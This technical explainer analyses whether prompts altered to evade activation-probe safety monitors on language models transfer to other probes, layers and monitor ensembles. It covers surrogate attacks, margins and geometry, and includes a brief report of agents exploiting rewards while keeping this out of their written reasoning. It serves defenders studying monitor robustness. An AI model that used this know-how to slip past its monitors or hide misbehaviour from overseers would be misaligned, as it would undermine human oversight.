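# Transfer of probe-evading inputs across layers, probe architectures and monitor ensembles

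## Activation probes, evading inputs and what transfer means

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a text using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The score might measure, for instance, how strongly the text resembles a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers use probes to catch harmful requests before the model answers them. Like all classifiers, probes make mistakes, and someone who wants a harmful answer can look for a wording that the probe misclassifies.

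The usual response is to run more than one detector. A developer may put probes at several layers of the model, or combine a probe with another kind of detector, hoping that one will catch an input that evades another. This works only to the extent that the detectors fail on different inputs. An input transfers when it was found by searching against one detector and also evades a second detector that was not used in the search.

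### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers (several thousand in a large model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a new vector from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. It repeats this process to generate the rest of the reply.

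An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output: h₁ = h₀ + r₁, then h₂ = h₁ + r₂, and so on. In a model with 40 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers, a prompt of 200 tokens yields 8,000 activations, or 32 million numbers. The activation at layer 21 is the activation at layer 20 plus layer 21's output, so probes at those two layers share much of their input.

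### How developers train a linear probe

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied image classifiers, so their results are only background here, but their procedure is still used. At each layer they fitted a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict what the picture showed from only that layer's activation h. They did not change the network, and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. They also point out that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Two teams that fit a linear probe to the same activations and labels with similar settings should therefore get nearly the same probe.

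With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the formula shrinks to a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ(s) for a prompt labelled harmful and −log(1 − σ(s)) for one labelled harmless, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The developer then picks a threshold τ, and the monitor flags every prompt whose score exceeds it.

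Suppose a probe on two-dimensional activations has weights w = (3, 4), bias b = −2 and threshold τ = 3. The activation h = (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it. The points that score exactly 3 form a straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and the distance from h to that line is the probe's margin on that input. The margin is the difference between the score and the threshold, divided by the length of w, which gives (8 − 3)/5 = 1.

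The labels come from large sets of example prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the prompts to a specification of permitted and restricted content, and the team put some of them into other languages, ciphers and known jailbreak templates (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get a model past its safety training). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, a hard domain because attackers' requests closely resemble those of professional network defenders.

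A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, and the probe has to reduce them to one score, most simply by averaging. For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Averaging does badly on long prompts, where a few harmful tokens are outweighed by many harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues' averaging probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier they tested. Their better variant takes the highest value of a moving average along the prompt. Developers also train MLP probes, whose hidden layers allow a curved boundary, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both use labels and a threshold in the same way.

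### Why developers use probes

The main alternative to a probe is to have another language model judge the text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes these as the two common approaches to monitoring. A monitor can prompt a model with a question about the text and use its answer, or it can use the output of a logistic regression fitted to hidden activations. Running a separate judge model adds to the cost of every request. Kramár and colleagues note that a judge as capable as the monitored model could double that cost. The separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier defence, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

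A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, it needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs billions. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at 0.1% of the model's own computation, compared with 25% for a large dedicated classifier. The 0.1% figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture confidential, but its order of magnitude is almost certainly right. At that overhead, their moving-average probe performed between two dedicated classifiers with overheads of 2% and 9%.

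Several large developers now use probes in production. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to guard against cyber misuse, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all of Claude's traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company still sends a random 5% of the traffic the probes do not flag to the next layer, because it is not yet sure that they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

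### What counts as an evading input

Take a harmful prompt x that the monitor flags, and an altered version x′. The altered version is an evading input if it meets two conditions:

- the monitor's score for x′ does not exceed the threshold τ;
- the model, given x′, still produces the harmful output.

Evasion would be trivial without the second condition, that the altered prompt still gets a harmful answer. Replacing the request with a question about soup lowers the score, but the attacker gets nothing useful. More realistically, an alteration might garble the prompt until the model misunderstands it or gives a useless reply. If 90 of 200 altered prompts score below the threshold and 30 of those 90 still get a harmful answer, 45% escape the monitor but the attack success rate is 15%. Papers that report only the escape rate overstate the danger.

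An argument in favour of probes also rests on the second condition. The probe scores the same activations that the model uses to produce its reply, so an alteration that removed every trace of the harmful request from them would presumably remove it from the reply as well. But an alteration need not remove every trace to evade a linear probe. Such a probe measures the activations along a single direction, w, and the request can survive in the thousands of directions that the probe ignores. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that probes might even be less robust to direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because probes sit inside the model being attacked.

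### What the attacker knows and does

A static attacker uses existing inputs that were made for another purpose or against another defence. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and searches for inputs that evade it, revising the input after each failure. Static tests provide little evidence of how well a defence resists adaptive attackers, and many of the tests in the literature on probes are static.

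Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not include attacks aimed at their probes. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from red-teamers whom Anthropic had invited to break its defences, and each of these prompts had drawn a harmful reply at the time. But the red-teamers were attacking Claude 3.5 models and did not know about the probes, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. The test in effect measures how well attacks transfer from the defences the red-teamers faced to the probes. It does not show how the probes would perform against someone trying to evade them. Kramár and colleagues did include adaptive red-teaming, and concede that their techniques do not much reduce its success rate.

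Attackers also differ in how much they can see. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which mostly reviews older work on image classifiers, uses the standard term "white-box" for an attacker with access to the target's architecture and parameters, and "black-box" for one without it. A white-box attacker on a probe has both the probe's weights w and b and the language model's weights, which are needed to compute the activation that the probe scores. A customer who reaches a model over the internet normally has neither and learns at most the monitor's verdict, which is one bit per attempt. Even that bit is noisy, because a refusal may come from the model rather than the monitor. An attacker who sees only verdicts can still be adaptive, but makes slower progress.

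Transfer matters to a defender mainly because it can make up for what an attacker doesn't know about the monitor. An attacker who cannot inspect the real monitor may be able to inspect a stand-in, which Gu and colleagues call a surrogate, and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the real monitor. Keeping a probe's weights secret protects it only to the extent that such inputs fail to transfer.

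### Transfer in a two-by-two table

In a hypothetical example, an attacker alters 100 harmful prompts, searching for changes that evade probe A. All 100 altered prompts still produce the harmful output. The defender then scores them with both probe A and probe B, which the attacker didn't use in the search.

| | Probe B misses | Probe B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A misses | 24 | 36 | 60 |
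| Probe A flags | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The search succeeded against probe A on 60 prompts, and 24 of these also get past probe B. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the fraction of inputs fooling the source that also fool the target, which here is 24/60, or 40%. These 24 shared failures would get past even a system that blocks whatever either probe flags.

The 40% miss rate needs a baseline, because B may have missed some of these prompts before anyone altered them. If B missed 6 of the 60 in their original wording, its miss rate rose from 10% to 40%, and only that rise is evidence that evasion transferred. If B had missed the same 24 before the changes, the table would look the same but provide no evidence of transfer.

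The transfer rate also depends on direction. In the table, A misses 24 of the 28 prompts that B misses, but this 86% is not the transfer rate from B to A, because nobody searched for prompts that evade B. To measure that rate, the defender would need to alter a new set of prompts against B and then score them with A.

### Why the false-positive rates have to match

Every number in the table depends on the two probes' thresholds. Suppose both probes flag 1% of harmless prompts. The defender then lowers B's threshold until it flags 5%, and B catches 15 of the 24 prompts that it used to miss. Measured transfer falls from 40% to 15%, although B's weights have not changed. Anyone who compared this B with the original A would mistake the effect of a higher false positive rate for resistance to transfer.

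The remedy is to compare probes at the same false-positive rate. The defender scores, say, 10,000 harmless prompts with each probe and sets its threshold so that exactly 100 of them score above it, a rate of 1%. The defender then compares the probes by recall, the share of harmful prompts that each one flags.

The harmless prompts must be the same for both probes, and they should resemble the traffic the monitor will handle. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows what can happen when they don't. It sets a probe's threshold on a broad mix of plainly harmful and harmless requests, then applies it to 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an incident. On a Llama model, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A false-positive rate depends on the probe, the threshold and the prompts, so a paper that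 reports the rate also needs to describe the prompts.

The right false-positive rate to fix depends on what the monitor does. A monitor that blocks requests outright must raise very few false alarms. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. A first-stage probe that only passes cases on can flag far more, and according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found recall at any single false-positive rate too noisy, so they average it over rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates count fully. Kramár and colleagues instead choose thresholds that minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. Both methods are reasonable, but they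 measure different things, so miss rates from the two papers can't be compared directly.

### Altered inputs and altered models

A probe can also fail because the model has changed. Penalising a model during training whenever a monitor flags it may favour misbehaviour that the monitor does not detect. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while keeping this out of their written reasoning. To avoid strengthening that tendency, the company leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor fires, and keeps the sample in training.

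Transfer, as defined above, concerns fixed models. The language model's weights don't change, so the same text always yields the same activations, and only the input varies. Training that hides activations changes the weights and with them the activations for every text, including texts nobody has altered. A probe may then miss a plainly worded request with no attacker present, and its developers would have to look for the cause in the training rather than the prompt.

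## Why an input that evades one linear probe may evade another

Two linear probes that read the same activation can differ only in their weights, biases and thresholds. When an attacker alters a prompt to evade one of them, the effect on the other depends largely on the angle between the two weight vectors and on how far above each threshold the prompt started. This follows from basic geometry, but it is harder to explain why two probes would have similar weights, and the research discussed here on that question mostly concerns image classifiers.

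### The angle between two weight vectors

Divide each probe's weights, bias and threshold by the length of its weight vector. No verdict changes, and the score minus the threshold now equals the margin. Call the rescaled weight vectors w₁ (probe A) and w₂ (probe B). Both have length 1. Now move an activation h a distance t directly against w₁, to h′ = h − t·w₁. Probe A's score falls by t, because w₁·w₁ = 1. For probe B,

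w₂·h′ = w₂·h − t(w₂·w₁) = w₂·h − t·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weight vectors. Probe B's score therefore falls by t·cos θ.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a margin of 4 on probe A and 3 on probe B. A displacement of 4 along A's direction brings A's score down to its threshold, so A no longer flags the prompt. If the cosine between the two probes' directions is 0.8, B's score falls by 3.2, which is more than its margin, so B misses the prompt too. If the cosine is 0.5, B's score falls by only 2, which leaves a margin of 1, so B still flags the prompt.

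The break-even cosine here is 3/4, the ratio of the two margins, but it applies only to an alteration that barely evades A. At a cosine of 0.5, a displacement of 6 would evade both probes, so a defender who tests only minimal alterations will underestimate how well larger ones transfer. At a cosine of zero, displacement along w₁ doesn't affect B's score, and at a negative cosine it raises B's score.

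Transfer can work in only one direction, even though the angle between the probes is the same either way. In the same example, the alteration found against A evades B, but an attacker who searches against B needs a displacement of 3. At a cosine of 0.8, this lowers A's score by 2.4, well below A's margin of 4, so the alteration doesn't evade A.

Real attackers edit words, and an edit will rarely move the activation directly opposite to w₁. It also produces a sideways displacement u, perpendicular to w₁, which doesn't affect A's score. B's score then falls by t·cos θ − w₂·u, so the sideways displacement can help or hurt the attacker. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, a sideways displacement that lowers B's score by another 1 makes B miss the prompt. An edit that makes the whole request look more innocent would probably lower both scores. The cosine predicts transfer well only if w₂·u is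 small.

### How similar two probes would be by chance

Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates and two probes have randomly chosen weight vectors. The squared cosines between a unit vector and 4,096 mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. A typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016. A displacement of 4 against one probe therefore lowers the other's score by about 0.06. Lowering B's score by its margin of 3 this way would take a displacement of 192.

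Probes trained on real activations aren't random, and activations may vary mostly within far fewer directions than the full space contains. But even if two probes' weight vectors lay within the same 100 dimensions and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would typically be only 0.1. Chance alignment therefore wouldn't explain frequent transfer between linear probes.

### A direction that works against every linear separator

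One possible cause is that the probes were fitted to the same examples. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved a result about this case in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. Let the training set consist of activations xᵢ with labels yᵢ, where yᵢ is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. A linear probe separates the set if w·xᵢ + b is positive for every harmful example and negative for every harmless one (b now includes the threshold). Of all the probes that separate the set, one has the largest margin, meaning that its boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example. Call its weight vector w*.

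The theorem is that moving any harmful training example far enough in the direction opposite w* will make every linear separator of the training set misclassify it, even separators the attacker has never seen.

The proof uses two standard facts about w*. It is a weighted sum of the training examples, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ with no αᵢ negative, and the weights balance between the classes, so that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other separator, with weights w and bias b. Because it classifies every example correctly, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0, and therefore yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −yᵢb. Substituting this into the sum gives

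w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −b Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

So every separator has a positive cosine with w*. Moving an example in the direction opposite to w* therefore steadily lowers the score that each separator gives it, and a large enough move takes the example across every separator's boundary.

Charles and colleagues also show that w·w* is at least γ·Σαᵢ, where γ is the separator's smallest margin on the training set. For weight vectors of length 1, Σαᵢ equals 1/γ*, where γ* is the largest achievable value of γ, so the cosine is at least γ/γ*. A probe that achieves 90% of the best possible margin therefore has a cosine of at least 0.9 with w* and lies within 26 degrees of it. Two such probes are at most 52 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is at least 0.62.

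The theorem guarantees that a common direction exists, but a search against one probe may not find it. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a harmful one at (0, 1) and a harmless one at (0, −1). Probes with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) and no bias both separate them, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with w* = (0, 1). But their cosine with each other is −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, so moving an activation directly against one probe makes the other more likely to flag it.

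The theorem also sets no limit on the distance, which can be very large for a probe that barely separates its training data. And it assumes that both probes classify every training example correctly, but real probes often misclassify some.

A second theorem in the same paper relaxes this last assumption by letting the two classifiers have different training sets, each with n examples drawn independently from the same source. It assumes that the weights have length at most B and the examples length at most R, that the two training runs are independent, and that each classifier is confidently right on all but a fraction ρ of its own training set. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction works against both classifiers on at least (1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n) examples from each set. The proof applies the first theorem to the examples that both classifiers get right.

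With 70,000 prompts per probe, ρ = 5% and BR = 10, the formula gives about 54,000 prompts from each set, or 77%. If BR is above about 112, the result is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Whether the theorem guarantees anything for a real probe depends on the size of that probe's weights and activations.

Charles and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Image changes designed to fool one classifier often fooled the others, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Changes designed to fool linear classifiers transferred poorly to neural networks.

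Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had earlier tested a direction that can be computed without a classifier, the difference between the average images of two classes. They trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then shifted each image a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and less sharply, from 99.9% to 76%, for a convolutional network. In all four models, the final weights had a cosine between 0.51 and 0.79 with the difference between the class averages of the inputs to those weights. They found that any linear or quadratic model without this alignment was inaccurate.

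These results are old and come from an easy task, but they suggest that two accurate linear probes are likely to share a substantial component along the line from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

### Fragile features that different classifiers learn

The best-known explanation of transfer looks at what the training data contain, which the theorems about separators take as given. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it remains correlated after an attacker makes the worst change allowed, and non-robust if such a change can destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will use non-robust features as well as robust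 ones. Two classifiers trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features, and a change that exploits those features fools both.

As a hypothetical example, if most of the harmful prompts in a training set are blunt commands, a probe may learn to detect bluntness because it predicts the label well. A polite rewording removes the bluntness but leaves the request intact. A second probe trained on the same prompts would probably have learned to detect bluntness too, so the same rewording may evade both.

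To test whether the fragile features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new classifier on it and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It scored 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would answer wrongly. The new classifier still scored 43.7%.

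Their evidence on transfer is weaker. They made the relabelled images in the stricter version by attacking a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and then trained five network architectures on them. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by changes found against the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this, but it is a correlation across five data points.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed altered images that fool one classifier but don't transfer to others, and found that a new classifier can't learn anything general from them. So some evading inputs exploit something other than features of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots that are specific to one set of trained weights. When they repeated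 the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with images chosen not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% for random wrong labels and 7.8% for fixed ones, which is about the level of guessing.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common the two kinds are. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting points. They counted an altered image as exploiting a bug in the attacked network if it barely changed the copies' combined output, and as exploiting features of the data if it changed that output about as much as swapping in a genuine picture of the other class would.

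The mix depended heavily on the size of the change. With pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the full range, 64.3% of the successful alterations had less than a tenth of the effect of such a swap. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Larger alterations were therefore more likely to exploit something the network's copies had also learned, rather than a quirk of that one network.

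The measure classifies an image by whether it transfers, so it can't by itself explain transfer. As a separate check, Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips and colour shifts used in training to the altered images. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary altered images kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of the images built not to transfer went back to their correct label. The bugs therefore seem to be narrow regions that a small change can move an image out of. The authors add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

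### Aligned gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) is closer to the two-probe calculation. It identifies two conditions for transfer, both involving the gradient, which lists how fast a classifier's score changes with each coordinate of the input. The gradients of the surrogate and the target must point in similar directions, and the target's gradient must be large.

Both conditions follow from a first-order approximation. A change of size ε directly against the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's score by roughly ε·|g₂|·cos φ, where |g₂| is the length of the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. For a linear probe that reads an activation, the gradient is the weight vector, which is the same everywhere, so the approximation is exact. Rescaling the weights to length 1 removes the factor |g₂| and leaves t·cos θ.

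An attacker who can only change the text affects the activation through the language model, so the relevant angle is between the probes' gradients with respect to the edits, rather than between their weight vectors. Take again the two probes with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is −0.28. Suppose that edits to the prompt move the activation ten times as easily along the second coordinate as along the first. The gradients with respect to the edits are then (0.8, 6) and (−0.8, 6), whose cosine is 0.97. Almost any edit that lowers one score will lower the other, although the weight vectors are slightly opposed.

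A model amplifies some input changes more than others when it computes a layer's activations, and this affects every probe on that layer. Comparing only two probes' weight vectors can therefore be misleading. A defender would learn more by measuring how much real edits change both scores. Text also changes in whole tokens, so gradients only roughly predict an edit's effect.

### How many directions transfer

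A single shared direction would be relatively easy to defend against, so Tramèr and colleagues asked how many there are. Their method uses the fact that at most 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient. For a linear probe with a margin of 4 and a displacement of 20, α is 4/20 = 0.2, which allows 25 mutually perpendicular directions that each take the activation down to the threshold. These displacements are five times as long as the direct route, which needs only 4.

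They applied the method to two fully connected networks trained on MNIST. On average they found 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the network they were attacking, and 24.87 of these also fooled the other network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other one 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred. The number of directions that fool both networks evidently varies a lot from pair to pair, even on an easy dataset.

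They also measured distances to the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs, the two models' boundaries lay closer to each other than to the images, which is why a little overshoot is usually enough for transfer. In one test, the target was a network trained on altered images to resist attack. An image had to move 1.64 on average to cross the undefended network's boundary and a further 0.63 to cross the defended network's. The total of 2.27 was well within the attack's limit of 5.

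Later support for a compact shared subspace is modest. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 altered versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images and reports some evidence of such a subspace for alterations produced by attacking robustly trained models.

The activations that a linear probe misses fill the half of the space on one side of its boundary, rather than a subspace. Two such halves always overlap unless the weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so activations that evade both probes almost always exist. Pairs of probes differ in whether a search against one probe ends up in the overlap and, if it doesn't, in how much farther the attacker has to move the activation to reach it.

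Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They had trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s, and images altered to fool one model also fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then marked two central pixels in every image, with opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. Only the quadratic model can use this mark, because the mark depends on the product of the two pixels. Both models remained accurate and easy to fool, but changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Two detectors can therefore be accurate and fragile on the same task without sharing their failures, but they have to rely on different evidence.

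### What predicts transfer between deepfake detectors

These older studies mostly compare a handful of models. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared 60 detectors that classify images of faces as real or manipulated. They trained one for every combination of six backbones (the main network that processes the image), two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images.

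They altered 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, using two attack procedures: AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. They then tested the altered images on each of the other 59 detectors, counting only images that the target had flagged before the alteration.

Both attacks fooled the detector they targeted more than 99% of the time. On average, only 7.21% of the images altered with AutoAttack and 19.52% of those altered with the Carlini–Wagner version also fooled another detector, but these rates varied widely between pairs of detectors. To find out what made transfer more likely, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant properties fixed.

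| Property that both detectors share | Extra transfer with AutoAttack (percentage points) | Extra transfer with the Carlini–Wagner version (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that two detectors with the same backbone may have similar decision boundaries near each image, and that two detectors trained on the same data may learn the same cues. They didn't measure gradients or internal features, so this remains a guess. They also trained each of the 60 configurations only once, so they can't tell how much of each difference comes from random variation between training runs.

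Low average transfer was a poor sign of safety. Mamede and colleagues checked whether each image had at least one alteration, made against any of the other 59 detectors, that fooled the target. On average, 96.37% of the images did. The figure was still 64.48% after they excluded every source detector that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of its manipulated images. These figures are upper bounds for an attacker who gets no feedback, because that attacker couldn't pick the right alteration for each image. But they show that a defender can't infer much from testing a monitor against inputs found on one surrogate.

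### Two probes on one language model

None of these studies tested probes on a language model, and some of their findings should carry over better than others. The cosine calculation applies exactly to any two linear probes at the same layer and token position, and so does the first theorem of Charles and colleagues if both probes separate the same training activations. Neither result shows which displacements an attacker can produce by editing text.

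The fragile-features explanation probably applies to probes too. A probe can only use information that the language model has already computed, so the same features are available to two probes trained on the same labels. Two probes on one language model also share its trained weights, whereas detectors with the same backbone in the deepfake study had separately trained weights. I would expect this sharing to favour transfer, but that is an extrapolation, and the percentages from the deepfake study shouldn't be read as forecasts for probes. Neither should the counts of shared directions on MNIST, since an attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously but has to replace whole words.

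The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues would be worth repeating on probes. A researcher could alter prompts until probe A's classification of them flipped, relabel them with the new classifications, and train a new probe on the relabelled prompts. If the new probe could separate unaltered harmful prompts from unaltered harmless ones, the alterations must have changed features that carry real information about harm.

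Among image classifiers, an input that exploits a bug in one network's weights mostly fails to work on other networks, because their weights are different. A linear probe can have few bugs of this kind, since retraining it gives nearly the same weights, but the language model it reads can have many. If an odd string of text makes the language model compute a misleading activation, every probe that reads the activation receives the same misleading input. An input that exploits a quirk of one language model could therefore transfer to every probe on that model, even if it would never transfer to another language model.

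## Probes at other layers and token positions

An input that evades a probe at layer 10 may or may not evade one at layer 20. Much of the activation passes through the layers in between unchanged, but those layers also alter it, so the two probes don't receive the same misleading values, as two probes on the same activation would. Transfer across token positions is similarly uncertain, because a probe on the prompt and a probe on the reply read activations computed at different times and from different text.

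### How an edit to the prompt reaches later layers

Suppose that two probes read the last token of the prompt, one at layer 10 and one at layer 20, and that an attacker edits an earlier part of the prompt. Let δ₁₀ be the resulting shift at layer 10, meaning the activation after the edit minus the activation before it. Layer 11 adds its output to the residual stream, and because its input has changed, its output changes too, by an amount c₁₁. The shift at layer 11 is therefore δ₁₀ + c₁₁. Repeating this for every layer up to 20 gives

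δ₂₀ = δ₁₀ + (c₁₁ + c₁₂ + … + c₂₀)

The residual stream carries the original shift forward, and each layer adds its own reaction. If the layer-20 probe has weights w₂₀, scaled to length 1, its score changes by

w₂₀·δ₂₀ = w₂₀·δ₁₀ + w₂₀·(c₁₁ + … + c₂₀)

The w₂₀·δ₁₀ term is the same calculation as for two probes at a single layer. If the edit moves the layer-10 activation a distance t directly opposite to the layer-10 probe's weight vector, this term equals −t·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two probes' weight vectors. The remaining term depends on how the ten layers in between process the altered activation.

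Between neighbouring layers, only one layer's reaction adds to the inherited shift, and it is usually modest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a finding that models keep 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy when researchers delete or swap adjacent layers. Transfer between neighbouring layers should therefore resemble transfer between two probes on the same layer. Between distant layers, the reactions can outweigh the inherited shift, and the angle between the probes becomes a poor guide to transfer.

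### How far concept directions turn with depth

The cosine in the inherited term would be close to 1 if a model encoded a concept along the same direction at every layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much the direction changes between layers in 29 base models (models without chat training) for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility. For each concept, he used matched pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. At every layer, he averaged the final-token activations separately for sentences with and without the concept, and took the direction from one average to the other.

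He then divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the two groups were furthest apart, and compared the directions at the start and end of each region. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and the cosine was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the 493 combinations of model and concept. Estimation error can't explain a turn of this size, because it would lower the cosine only to about 0.97. From the end of a region to the next layer, the mean cosine was 0.828. The largest turn between adjacent layers in each combination was much bigger, with an average cosine of 0.62.

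The harmful prompt in the earlier example has a margin of 4 on probe A and 3 on probe B. Counting only the inherited term, if the cosine between the probes is 0.828, the smallest shift that evades A lowers B's score by 3.3, so B also misses the prompt. If the cosine is 0.285, the shift lowers B's score by only 1.1, and B still catches the prompt. The attacker would have to lengthen the same shift from 4 to 10.5 to evade B as well. A cosine of 0.285 is still far above the 0.016 expected by chance.

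These directions are differences between averages, and a trained probe's weights may not match them. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the two methods for distinguishing reasoning from memorisation at each layer of a 28-layer model and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.85. The two methods therefore differ at one layer by about as much as Henry's directions typically turn between neighbouring layers, and by much less than those directions turn across a whole region.

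Concepts also differ in how much their directions rotate across layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined steering directions, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in models with 28 to 34 layers. Most directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier-layer versions with depth, but one built from a risk persona kept a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. No one has shown whether a typical harmful-request direction rotates as much as most of these or as little as the risk-persona direction.

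A probe can still work after the direction it was trained to detect has rotated moderately. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful requests, trained on base models, to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each base, without retraining the probes. The further training had rotated the harmfulness direction by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82), but the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as reliably as before. These rotations are between models rather than layers, but 35 degrees is close to Henry's average for a single step between layers. If two layers' directions differ by that little, their probes will probably fail on many of the same inputs.

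### Perpendicular probes can still fail together

Probes at two layers can be nearly perpendicular even when the later probe depends entirely on what the earlier one reads, because the layers between them can move the same information to a different direction. A large angle between the probes is therefore not enough reason for a defender to choose those two layers.

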